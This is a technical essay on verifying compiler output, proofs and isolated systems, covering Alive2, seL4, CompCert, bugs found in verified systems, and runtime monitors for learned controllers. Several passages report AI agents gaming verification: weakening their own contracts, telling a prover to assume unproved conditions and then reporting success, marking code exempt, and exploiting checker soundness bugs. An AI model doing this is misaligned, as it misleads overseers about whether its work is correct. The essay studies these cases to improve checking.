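Widely used compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift are built on LLVM, which translates a program into an intermediate language, improves it in a series of passes, and then generates machine code. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) considered it impractical to verify LLVM's 2.6 million lines of C++. Their tool, also called Alive2, instead compares individual functions before and after a pass.

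One of the bugs it found was in code that adds four 8-bit integers. Slightly simplified, LLVM made this change:

```
before           after
t = a + b        t = a + c
u = t + c        u = b + d
r = u + d        r = t + u
```

The new version is faster because the processor can compute a + c and b + d with one instruction. The order of the additions matters here, though it would not in ordinary arithmetic, because each addition carried a flag that let the compiler assume it would not overflow. If a flagged addition overflows, its result is poison, LLVM's marker for an undefined value. Poison spreads to every sum that includes it, and a program that branches on it has undefined behaviour.

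Alive2 represents each result as a value v and a condition p, which is true when the result is poison. Write over(x, y) to mean that x + y falls outside the range from −128 to 127. If the four inputs are ordinary numbers, then:

p_before = over(a, b) or over(a + b, c) or over(a + b + c, d)

p_after = over(a, c) or over(b, d) or over(a + c, b + d)

The change is correct if the new code refines the old. For all inputs, whenever p_before is false, p_after must also be false and the two values must be equal. Alive2 negates this statement and asks Z3, an automatic solver, for numbers that satisfy the negation:

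not p_before and (p_after or v_before ≠ v_after)

If no such numbers exist, the optimisation is correct for all 2³² combinations of inputs. Here, one counterexample is a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100. The old code's running totals are 0, 100 and 0, all within range. The new code starts by computing 100 + 100, which overflows. The fix was to drop the flag from the new additions so that they wrap round. Then p_after is always false and the two values always match, so the solver finds no counterexample.

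Refinement works in one direction only. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, gives the example of a function that divides x by y and a new version that does the same but returns 8888 if y is zero. Replacing the first with the second is correct because division by zero is undefined behaviour in LLVM. The reverse change would be wrong because it would replace a defined result with undefined behaviour.

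A compiler can make this mistake without changing any arithmetic. *Alive2 Part 2* gives the example of merging `if (x) { if (y) ... }` into `if (x & y) ...`. When x is false, the original doesn't use y, but the merged version does, so its behaviour is undefined if y is poison.

### What Alive2 found and what it missed

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite, in which about 36,000 functions test this kind of change. They reported 47 new bugs. By the time of publication, 28 had fixes, seven written by Lopes and colleagues and the rest by LLVM's developers. The tests had been passing because most check only the form of the output. For instance, a test for replacing a division by 8,192 with a shift of 13 bits might check only that the output contains a shift.

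Some of the errors came from the language reference, which is written in English and was vague in places. It allowed at least five readings of how an instruction that chooses between two values should treat poison. Different parts of the compiler relied on different readings, so it miscompiled real programs. Alive2's developers had to get the LLVM community to agree on a meaning before anyone could say which part was wrong.

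Alive2 does not provide the guarantee in Leroy's definition. Its developers wanted no false alarms, so the tool raises no alarm when it can't decide. It also follows loops only up to a fixed number of iterations. When Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 randomly chosen known bugs, it missed seven. One of the seven appeared only after about 65,000 iterations of a loop, and five involved function calls that changed a caller's local variables, which Alive2 assumed could not happen.

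Alive2 has more difficulty with ordinary programs than with test cases. Compiling the database SQLite produced about 12,200 pairs of functions to compare. Alive2 proved 2,314 of them (19%) correct and found 38 violations. It ran out of time or memory on 2,202 and could not handle features used in another 7,543. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

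*Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles et al., 2025) extended the method to the part of LLVM that generates code for 64-bit Arm processors. Its tool, arm-tv, translates the machine code back into the intermediate language and passes both versions to Alive2. It has found 45 new bugs. In one, the program replaced one byte in a 16-byte block, and the compiler reduced this to one instruction that wrote to the block's address plus an index. If the index was above 15, the instruction overwrote unrelated memory. LLVM now keeps only the lowest four bits of the index, so a bad index can change the wrong byte of the block but nothing outside it.

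Even with ten minutes per function, arm-tv timed out on 40% of functions from a standard set of benchmark programs, compared with 3.1% of those from LLVM's tests. *Translation validation for LLVM’s RISC-V Backend* (Briles and Regehr, 2025) applies the same approach to RISC-V processors.

### seL4 from C to machine code

The aim for seL4 was to extend an existing proof from the C code to the machine code, which took more than finding bugs. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein first tried compiling the kernel with CompCert. But CompCert's formal definition of C was written for Coq and seL4's for Isabelle, and the two might have differed on code that deliberately breaks the C standard, as kernels sometimes must. They therefore used the ordinary compiler gcc and checked its output against the same definition of C that the seL4 proof relied on.

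The first step is to turn the machine code into mathematical functions. For example, gcc compiles a C function that returns (i + j) / 2 into an addition and a shift to the right by one bit. A decompiler converts these instructions into a formula and uses a formal model of the Arm processor to prove that the formula describes them. Automatic solvers then compare each formula with the C function. For a loop, the tool looks for a point in the C loop and a point in the compiled loop that the two programs reach in step. It then proves by induction that the variables correspond each time they reach those points.

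At gcc's first level of optimisation, the tool proved 234 of 260 functions in 59 minutes. The other 26 were outside the original seL4 proof, mostly because they control hardware directly. At the second level, which seL4 normally uses, it proved only 145 of 225. Most of the outright failures came from loops that gcc had rearranged so much that the tool found no matching points. A failure doesn't mean gcc made a mistake, and Sewell and colleagues found no real compiler bugs. But anyone who wants the proof to cover the machine code has to use the first level, which makes system calls 15–20% slower.

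The solvers have replaced gcc in the trusted base, and solvers have bugs too. Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3 that could make it return a wrong answer. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work towards repeating the seL4 check with more dependable tools.

### Validated passes in CompCert

Some parts of CompCert, such as register allocation, also use validation. Register allocation decides which variables to keep in the processor's few registers and which to move to memory. Good allocators use elaborate strategies that are hard to prove correct. Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* notes that checking an allocation is much easier.

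*Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) describes a validator that works backwards through the code, keeping a list of which variable must be in which place. Suppose the source instruction is z = x + y, and the compiled one adds register B to register A, leaving the sum in A. If later code needs z in A, then x must be in A and y in B before the addition, so the validator replaces the first requirement with the other two. If later code also needs an unrelated variable w in A, the validator rejects the translation because the addition will have overwritten w.

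Rideau and Leroy proved in Coq that the compiled code behaves like the source whenever the validator accepts it. When variables didn't fit in registers, CompCert's verified allocator at the time stored them in memory after every assignment and reloaded them before every use. This simple strategy was acceptable on a PowerPC, which has many registers, but not on an x86 processor, which has few. With the validator, the developers could try better strategies without writing new proofs. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) describes a version of CompCert that also combines an unproved scheduler, which reorders instructions, with a proved check of the result.

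### Code that comes with a proof

The allocator gives Rideau and Leroy's validator a map from the new instructions to the old ones. The map doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the validator checks it. Proof-carrying code goes further by having the producer supply a complete proof that the program has some property, such as memory safety. The user checks the proof with a small proof checker before running the program.

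For the C function that copied bytes, the proof would contain the loop invariant, which the checker can verify mechanically even if finding it took ingenuity. The user needs to trust the checker and the statement of the property, but not the compiler, the programmer or whoever found the proof. Unlike translation validation, this method does not compare the output with a source program, so a memory-safe program that does the wrong thing will pass.

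All these methods need a precise statement of what counts as a correct output. For a compiler, the source program serves as that statement, since the compiled program has to do what the source does. The methods also need a checker that is much simpler than the producer, or at least easier to trust. Alive2 has about 23,000 lines of its own code, roughly a hundredth of LLVM's size, though it also depends on Z3.

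If the checker can't decide, the user can reject the output, ask for another, or use a plainer version, such as less optimised code. Each option keeps the guarantee but sacrifices some speed or convenience. Accepting the output anyway gives up the guarantee for that output.

### Neural networks as producers

The producer can be very unreliable. Regehr and Livinskii's *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* describes Minotaur, a program that searches for more efficient ways to compute the values in a piece of code. It generates a huge number of candidates, nearly all wrong, and Alive2 rejects those that don't refine the original. If a neural network proposed the candidates instead, the check would be the same, and nobody would need to understand the network's weights.

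Proof assistants already make it possible to check a mathematical proof without checking the program that produced it. The language model used by He and colleagues failed to prove some of the seL4 theorems, which is inconvenient but not dangerous, because Isabelle accepted no false proofs in their place. The xv6 theorem also doesn't depend on any claim about how Claude works.

Some plans can also be checked. Suppose a network plans a delivery round in which a van must reach 50 addresses, each within a given hour, and drive less than 100 kilometres. A short program can add up the distances and times and confirm that the plan meets every condition, even if finding the plan required a long search. Confirming that no shorter round exists would be far harder. The check also relies on the map, so a plan that passes can still fail if a road is closed.

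Someone has to supply a specification for a program written by a network. The network can then write a proof that covers every input, or a checker can examine the output of each run. A checker for a sorting program only has to confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

A network that can keep trying until something passes will test the checker harder than an ordinary compiler does. Minotaur provides some evidence of how well a checker copes, because it generates many wrong candidates that Alive2 could accept by mistake. Regehr and Livinskii also deliberately generated pairs of programs with different results, to see whether Alive2 would miss the difference. Neither method found many mistakes, though they suspect that some remain in features that neither one exercised. Whatever produces the output must also be unable to change the specification. Minotaur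 can't change the definition of refinement, but the xv6 agents sometimes weakened their own contracts.

Many tasks that people use neural networks for have no such specification. To check that a photograph shows a pedestrian, a program would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Nobody has one, which is why people train networks for the task. A second network could check the first, but then the second network's weights would be in the trusted base.

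A program can check some things about a summary, such as whether every quotation and figure matches the original, but it can't check in the same way whether the summary left out the most important point. Advice is even harder to check. Whether someone should accept a job depends on what they want and what happens afterwards, and they won't find out how the other choice would have gone. Engineers can limit what a system does with an answer they can't check, but the answer may still be wrong.

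## Bugs found in verified systems

A program can fail even after a checker has accepted a proof about it. The bug may be in unverified code around the proved part, in the runtime or hardware model underneath, in the specification, or, more rarely, in the checker itself. Researchers have tested several verified systems and found bugs in all of these places.

### Unverified code around the proof

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared checksums of their variables. Csmith had to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard, because a program with undefined behaviour can legitimately give different answers. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler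 silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

One of the compilers was CompCert. Six of its bugs were in the front end, which prepares the source code for the verified passes and had no proof at the time. For example, CompCert compiled a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)` so that it returned 0 (false). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes after about six years of processor time, although they found bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer later extended the proofs to part of the front end.

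In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a proof about the protocol that keeps the copies consistent. The researchers read the code and ran it with a tool that duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the thin layer connecting the verified code to the network and the disk.

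Verdi saved a snapshot of its state after every 1,000 events, but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between those steps lost data. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. If an old packet arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer value.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols. In a year's sample of 555 bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But they give a reason to expect fewer bugs in verified code. One mistake in unverified code is enough to violate a property, while a verified component can violate a proved property only if the code has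 a mistake and the specification or the checker has a matching one.

### Was lean-zip correct?

lean-zip is an AI-written Lean version of zlib. Its theorem that decompression reverses compression covers every compression level and any data smaller than one gigabyte.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan set a Claude agent to attack the code in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the compiled code of lean-zip itself, but they did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

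One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The code read a file's size from the archive's header and requested that much memory without checking whether the archive was big enough to contain the file. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a file of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To make an array with room for n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, this sum wraps round to 23. The program then read data into a 23-byte block as if it had room for n bytes. A proof in Lean would not reveal this, because arrays in Lean's logic have no maximum size. Proofs about neural networks can have a similar gap between exact arithmetic and the rounded numbers that processors use.

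The article's title caused an argument on Hacker News. Critics said it implied that Lean had accepted a false proof, when developers could fix both bugs without changing the proof. One compared the title to blaming a test suite for a bug in a file it never tested. Gopinathan replied that the whole compiled program was a fair target, because someone who loses their bitcoins through a buffer overflow will not care that it was in the runtime, especially if the software was advertised as verified and bug-free.

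The critics are right about the theorem, since no proved statement turned out to be false. But the archive reader was part of lean-zip and ran whenever lean-zip opened a ZIP archive. The theorem also covers decompression only for data that lean-zip compressed, while an attacker can send any data. A later version, in slides by Lean (2026), lets the caller choose the size limit but has the same restriction. Calling the library "verified" without naming the functions and inputs covered misleads users about what they are getting.

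### The machine underneath

Csmith also exposed an error in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction that moved a pointer by −44,432 bytes, but the real instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so it can't go below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so CompCert's proof didn't rule out the invalid instruction. The assembler rejected it, and users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

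Verdi had a bug in a function that Coq had generated from verified code. The function builds a list of the requests that a server has missed by calling itself once for each entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof did not cover stack memory, so the function could be correct in Coq and still crash.

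While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the tool that translates the official RISC-V processor model into Lean, and another in the model itself. They tested their model of the whole computer by running small programs on an emulator, a board or a simulated processor. Each program wrote its results to a 4-kilobyte page of memory, and they then tried to prove that the model could produce the same page. When several cores raced to use the same memory, a program could give different results on different runs, and each result needed its own proof.

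The hardware model has to allow everything the hardware can do. Allowing behaviour that never happens makes the kernel harder to verify, but the theorem still applies. If the model omits something the hardware does, the kernel may fail in exactly that case. Testing can reveal an omission only if the behaviour occurs during a test, and the disk could be tested only on the emulator.

### What the specification leaves out

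Computers often resend a request when they don't receive a reply, so a server may get the same request twice. If the request is to add one to a counter, the server should do so only once. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues turned off the check for duplicates by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.

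IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They said they had known about the omission and that the program using their library could handle duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Even if they were right, a later programmer could have broken the check without any warning from the verifier.

To look for such gaps, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification may not require what the disabled code did. The tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled IronFleet's duplicate check, depending on which function it was changing.

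*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK. A person wrote 1,800 of the lines, and AI agents wrote the rest. The prover verified all 49,280 conditions it generated from the code. The proofs established functional correctness for a few components, such as the hash functions, but mostly just the absence of run-time errors for the network protocols and the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

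Two bugs in that second group show how little this can mean. In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the two computers derive their encryption keys by hashing several values joined together. The standard requires the order K, H, X, session_id, but the agent's code used K, X, H, session_id. The code had no run-time errors, and the opening exchange with another computer seemed to work because it didn't use the derived keys. The mistake was discovered when OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, couldn't decrypt the first encrypted packet.

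The other bug was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. The agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the algorithm. That version passed its official tests, and only the tests for the larger versions revealed the bug. The proof covered only run-time errors and did not specify the encoding, so Philipp's description of the bug as a correct proof of a wrong specification does not fit.

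Tests written by the same agent might have repeated its misunderstanding of the standard. OpenSSH was a better check because other people wrote it. Yang and colleagues' results support testing against independent software, since they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a Csmith program.

Assumptions can also hide gaps. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some of the conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and banned it, but the agent then began marking code as exempt from proof. People add assumptions for convenience too. The newsletter Computer Things describes a function that pads text to a given width. The function is much easier to prove correct if you assume the text contains only basic English characters. The proof would be valid, but the function could still misalign text in other scripts.

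### Bugs in the checker

The most alarming tool bug that Fonseca and colleagues found was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier. This program stopped reading the verifier's output at the first summary line, which could report no errors even if the underlying solver had crashed. The crash message came later in the output, so the program missed it and would pass any code, even code that asserted something false. This happened in practice because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed whenever it started.

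In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a string. Given an enormous starting position, the function should return an empty string by its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Using both versions, the security company could prove that an empty string equalled a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

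Trail of Bits stresses that the bug was outside Lean's kernel. The false proof used `native_decide`, a command that proves a statement by running compiled code, which adds the compiler and runtime to the trusted base. Lean records this as an extra axiom, which anyone can see by listing the axioms the theorem depends on. Lean's developers fixed the function within five days.

Two months earlier, people had found bugs in the kernel itself. Lean (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so the bug didn't affect people who checked untrusted proofs with Lean's recommended tool, comparator.

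A second kernel bug was more serious because it worked even against comparator. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explains that the kernel failed to check part of certain data-type definitions, which let an attacker pass off a value of one type as another. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture (a famous problem about whole numbers) that exploited this bug. Lean accepted the proof and listed no extra axioms, and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it too. According to the Lean project, nanoda did not have the same bug, but the proof also exploited a different one that nanoda's developers had only just fixed.

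These exploits need deliberately strange definitions, so they are unlikely to appear in an honest proof. They matter more when an AI agent is trying anything that might make the checker accept its work, because the source of a proof is irrelevant only if the kernel is correct. The official account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, mentions that Kumar had AI assistance. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs".

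### When only a small part is verified

The table sorts the bugs from the three studies that tested finished systems. The last column counts proved properties that the code violated even when the proof's assumptions held.

| | Code around the proof | Runtime or machine model | Specification | Checker and its tools | Proved properties that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, excluding crashes | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
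| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fonseca and colleagues count 11 bugs in the connecting layer, including Verdi's stack overflow. Eight were in Verdi and three in Chapar. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none. Three systems are too few to establish a pattern, but this is the result one would expect if most surviving bugs are in unverified code.

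A partial retrofit leaves much more code unverified than any of these projects did. If bugs were spread evenly through a program and verification removed all of them from a tenth of it, nine-tenths of the bugs would remain. Verifying the tenth that handles hostile data improves the odds of removing serious bugs. But programmers wrote the surrounding code before there was a contract to meet, so it may break the verified part's assumptions more often than code designed alongside a proof.

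The places where verified and unverified code meet deserve the most testing. In the distributed systems, the connecting code, specifications and supporting tools totaled only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these parts that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Testing can't rule out a stray write from unverified C code into a verified component's data, so the component's guarantee still depends on the memory safety of all the code that shares its memory.

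## Containing the unverified part

A stray write from unverified code can corrupt a verified component only if the code can reach that component's memory. Isolation removes that access. The old code keeps running, bugs included, on top of a mechanism that limits which memory it can touch and which messages it can send. Engineers then have to decide what the rest of the system can tolerate from the old code, instead of working out everything it was supposed to do.

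### From one virtual machine to several

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a gradual way to isolate parts of an existing system, using the example of a self-flying aircraft with two computers. The flight computer controls the motors, and the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. All the mission computer's software originally ran as one large program on Linux.

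Engineers first put the program and Linux together in a virtual machine on top of seL4, which is proven to isolate the programs it runs from one another. This adds no security by itself, since an attacker who breaks into the program still controls everything in it. But it lets the engineers split the program between several virtual machines. In the example, one holds the ground-station software and another the camera-based navigation, while a small separate component manages their shared network. The parts can communicate only through channels the engineers set up. Splitting the program further gives stronger isolation, but takes more engineering work and more communication between the parts.

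The engineers then rewrite critical parts, one at a time, to run directly on seL4 without Linux. In the example, they move the encryption, the ground-station link and the mission manager, and leave the camera and WiFi software where it is. An attacker who takes over the camera's virtual machine can at worst send wrong data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives.

All this depends on giving each part the right permissions. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, which the CAmkES tool generates from a description of the parts and their connections. It also generates an Isabelle proof that the permissions allow the connections described and no others. As with translation validation, users don't have to trust the generator.

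### The Little Bird helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used this approach on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer | 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux | seL4, with critical communication and control functions rewritten and the camera software still on Linux |
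| Flight computer | 20,000 lines of C | The commercial operating system VxWorks, with input, output and the outer control loop rewritten |

The new code was written in Ivory, a restricted language that rules out memory errors and most undefined behaviour. Ivory doesn't establish functional correctness, so most of the rewritten code had one of the weaker guarantees. Boeing needed VxWorks for the flight computer's hardware, although VxWorks had no proof comparable to seL4's. The team accepted this because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer. Boeing's engineers did the work, with some support from the researchers who had developed the tools.

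DARPA hired professional penetration testers, the Red Team, to attack the helicopter before and after the changes. They broke into the original version within an hour, through configuration and memory errors in third-party components, and could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked. For the new version, they had the design documents, source code and compiled programs. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* says they tried for six weeks to break in and failed. DARPA then gave them full control of the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it, and they could not get out of the virtual machine.

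In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight, with people on board. One attack used a doctored USB device to plant a virus in the data-logging software. The virus was meant to spread from there and disable the camera. In another, malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's route. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew on safely.

The proofs covered the kernel's isolation and much of its configuration, but the argument from there to the security of the whole helicopter was informal. DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition" therefore goes slightly beyond what was proved. The network component was ordinary C, and most of the tool that built the final system was unverified. Those parts are supported by good evidence rather than proof, since skilled attackers with the source code failed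 to get through.

The requirements also excluded some attacks. Nobody can stop an enemy from jamming a radio link, so the team required only that the helicopter respond sensibly when the link failed. The team assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one to crash, so someone who stole an authorised user's identity could destroy the helicopter without breaking the isolation.

### Sandboxing libraries in Firefox

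*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes RLBox, which can isolate a library inside the browser's own process. A separate virtual machine would be clumsy for a library such as an image decoder, which the browser calls for each row of pixels. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) explains that Firefox's developers compile the library to WebAssembly, a low-level code format, then translate that back into C and compile it with the rest of the browser. The resulting code can't access memory outside its own region or jump to unexpected places in Firefox.

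Most of the work is on Firefox's side of the boundary, because its programmers had assumed the libraries were trustworthy. For example, the JPEG library passes Firefox the number of input bytes to skip. If Firefox moved its pointer by that amount without checking, a compromised library could move the pointer outside the buffer. RLBox gives every value from a library a type that marks it as tainted. The C++ compiler then rejects code that uses the value unsafely until a programmer adds a check. These checks are like the boundary checks in gradual typing, except that programmers write the conditions themselves.

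In six libraries, RLBox found 100 places that needed such a check. Narayan and colleagues covered them with 35 short functions. Writing these functions was the hardest part of the work because it required knowing what each value was supposed to mean. Isolating a library took a little over two days on average. With an earlier sandboxing mechanism, web pages took 3% longer to load and peak memory use rose by 25%.

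Firefox now isolates six libraries by default. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* notes that builds for big-endian processors link these libraries in as ordinary code, so the RLBox calls are still in the source but don't isolate anything.

The design assumes that the 35 checking functions are correct. It also suits only components that need few privileges to do their job. An attacker who takes over an isolated image decoder can corrupt or perhaps leak some images, but one who takes over the JavaScript engine already controls the web page, so isolating the engine would achieve very little.

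### Harmful messages through permitted channels

Isolated parts still have to communicate, and a permitted channel can carry a harmful message. Hardin, Slind and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Verified Architectural Components for Critical Systems*, address part of this problem by putting verified filters on the channels. They were working on DARPA's later Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme (CASE). One of their filters checks the coordinates that a ground station sends to a drone:

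−90 ≤ latitude ≤ 90, −180 ≤ longitude ≤ 180, 0 ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000

The tool converts these conditions into a regular expression, a pattern describing which byte strings are acceptable. It proves that the pattern matches exactly the coordinates that meet the conditions, then generates a program for a verified compiler. The proof extends to the machine code. The filter forwards every message that matches and no others, and can't get stuck while processing a message. Regular expressions can't describe nested formats such as JSON, or rules in which one field's permitted values depend on another field.

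This filter would accept any point on Earth, including one in forbidden airspace. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds monitors. In its example, a drone's old mission planner runs unmodified in a Linux virtual machine. Filters check the messages going in and the flight plans coming out. One monitor raises an alert if a plan enters a forbidden zone, and another raises one if the planner stops responding.

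Engineers with no experience of formal methods also used the CASE tools to connect wireless tablets to the electronics of a CH-47F military helicopter in a laboratory. They finished on time and within budget. But nobody had updated seL4's proofs for the processor they used, so their kernel was not fully verified.

#### Authentic commands that cause crashes

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the ground station and can send correctly formed, authenticated commands. One command in MAVLink, a common drone protocol, opens a parachute. According to the documentation for ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, the drone must not be climbing when the parachute opens, but the software didn't check this. An attacker could therefore open the parachute during a climb and put the drone at risk.

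The DATUM monitor compares each command with the drone's state and with earlier commands. It blocks the parachute command if the drone is climbing, and if the ground station announces 25 waypoints, it must then send exactly 25. The monitor is needed because seL4 would otherwise deliver the parachute command during a climb. It also depends on isolation, since an attacker who took over the drone's operating system could otherwise bypass it by sending commands directly to the autopilot.

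In a simulation, the monitor delayed messages by about 0.25 milliseconds. With PX4, another autopilot, isolation raised the delay from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds, mostly because of a simple message-passing method that the researchers think they could improve. The monitor caught all three attacks in the study, but the researchers had written rules for those three. A rule can also block a useful action. Amorim and colleagues point out that a skilled pilot might break the parachute rule to slow down and avoid a head-on crash.

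### A learned controller with a verified backup

The Simplex architecture lets an unverified controller, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle, act only while a simpler, verified controller could still keep the system safe. This rule is more general than a list of bad commands, which would contain the network poorly because whether a command is dangerous depends on the vehicle's speed and position.

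Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. The combined system checks the fast program's output and uses the slow program if that output is wrong or late, so it always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is.

A command to a vehicle is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the vehicle would still be recoverable after carrying it out. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex modern controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the simpler controller can handle while the complex one is flying it.

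#### When the backup must brake

Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. The backup can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the learned controller could accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The car would then travel

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres

and reach 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 20.2² ÷ 10 = 40.80 metres. The backup must therefore take over if the gap is below 2.01 + 40.80 = 42.81 metres. In general, the learned controller may keep control for another cycle if

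d > vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B)

where d is the gap, v the speed, T the length of a cycle, A the greatest possible acceleration and B the braking power.

If the gap is 43 metres, the monitor lets the learned controller continue. In the worst case the car accelerates, and 0.1 seconds later the gap is 40.99 metres. The monitor then switches to the backup, which stops the car about 19 centimetres from the obstacle. The monitor does this without evaluating whether accelerating was sensible or using the network's weights.

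#### What the backup has to guarantee

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the backup or the switching mechanism, the backup runs in time, and the backup works correctly. The first property requires the kind of isolation seL4 provides.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup controller doesn't have to do the learned controller's job. A car's backup may only need to stop the car, but an aircraft's backup has to keep the aircraft flying, which takes a much more capable controller.

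*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the switching rule also has to be designed for each system. The rule's quality depends on how well the engineers know which states the backup can recover from, a difficulty that *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) discusses. If they can prove recovery from only some of those states, the backup will take over too early and leave much of the learned controller's ability unused. The guarantee fails if they overestimate what the backup can do. For example, on a wet road where braking slows the car by only 4 m/s², the car in the example would need 53.0 metres to stop, so switching at 42.8 metres would be too late.

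### Shielding and proofs about neural controllers

The braking calculation covers one cycle, but a proof of safety has to cover a trip of any length. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for systems in which a program makes decisions at certain moments and physical quantities change continuously in between. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of α. For the car, the theorem would be roughly

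d > v² / (2B) → [(control; motion)*] d > 0

The star means any number of repetitions. If the car can stop in time at the start, then after any number of cycles it has not hit the obstacle. The proof is by induction, as for the copying function, with the invariant that the car can still stop in time.

Here "control" stands for a whole set of permitted decisions, called a control envelope. The controller may brake fully, or choose any acceleration a, up to A, that leaves enough room to stop. For a car that is still moving at the end of the cycle, that condition is

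d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2B)

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes ModelPlex, a tool that derives such a condition from a proved envelope, and three ways to apply the condition to a neural network. In the simplest, a monitor checks the network's decision and uses the backup's instead if the network's breaks the condition.

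Shielding interferes less than a simple monitor does. Many networks give a probability for each possible action, so a shield can discard the unsafe actions and choose the most probable of the rest. Suppose the car is 42.5 metres from the obstacle, and the network ranks accelerating as most probable and holding speed as second. The shield rejects accelerating, which would need 42.8 metres, and chooses holding speed, which needs 2 + 40 = 42 metres. A simple monitor would have braked. Shielding can also operate during training. Both methods treat the network as a black box, and their guarantees apply only while the car and the road behave as the dL model describes.

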